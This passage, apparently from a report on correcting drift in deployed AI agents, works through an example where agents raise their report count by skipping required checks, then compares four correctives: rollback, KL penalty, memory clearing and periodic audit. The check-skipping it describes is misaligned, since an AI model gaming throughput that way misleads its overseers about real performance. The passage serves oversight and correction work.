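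Finally, a habit can inflate the skill score. Suppose the agents handled 100 reports a day before deployment and 140 after it, and 25 of the extra 40 came from skipping checks. Even a perfect corrective would bring them down to 115, so they would appear to have kept only 37.5% of their gain, although they had lost no real skill. The force should therefore use a score that gives no credit for work done by breaking the rules.

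### The four correctives compared

The figures below come from different models and tasks, so they show what each corrective can do in particular conditions but don't show which of the four works best.

| Corrective | What it undoes | What it leaves | Retention where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Changes to the weights since the chosen checkpoint | Memory, tools, workflow, and flaws older than the checkpoint | 0% for a full rollback; 93% on average for the last safe checkpoints in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs |
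| KL penalty | Nothing already learned; it limits new drift during training | Habits the reference already has, and new ones that earn enough reward | 0% for swapped algebra and 88% for school mathematics in Kaczér and colleagues' tests; 95% for SafeAnchor, which adds restricted updates and repairs |
| Clearing context and memory | Habits that depend on the deleted text | Weights, saved tools, workflow and other agents' records | 0% of skill held only in the deleted text, which cost Tablan and colleagues' agents about 38% or 62% of their successes; 100% of skill in the weights |
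| Periodic audit | Nothing, unless someone acts on the result | Everything the system has stored | 100% until someone applies another corrective |
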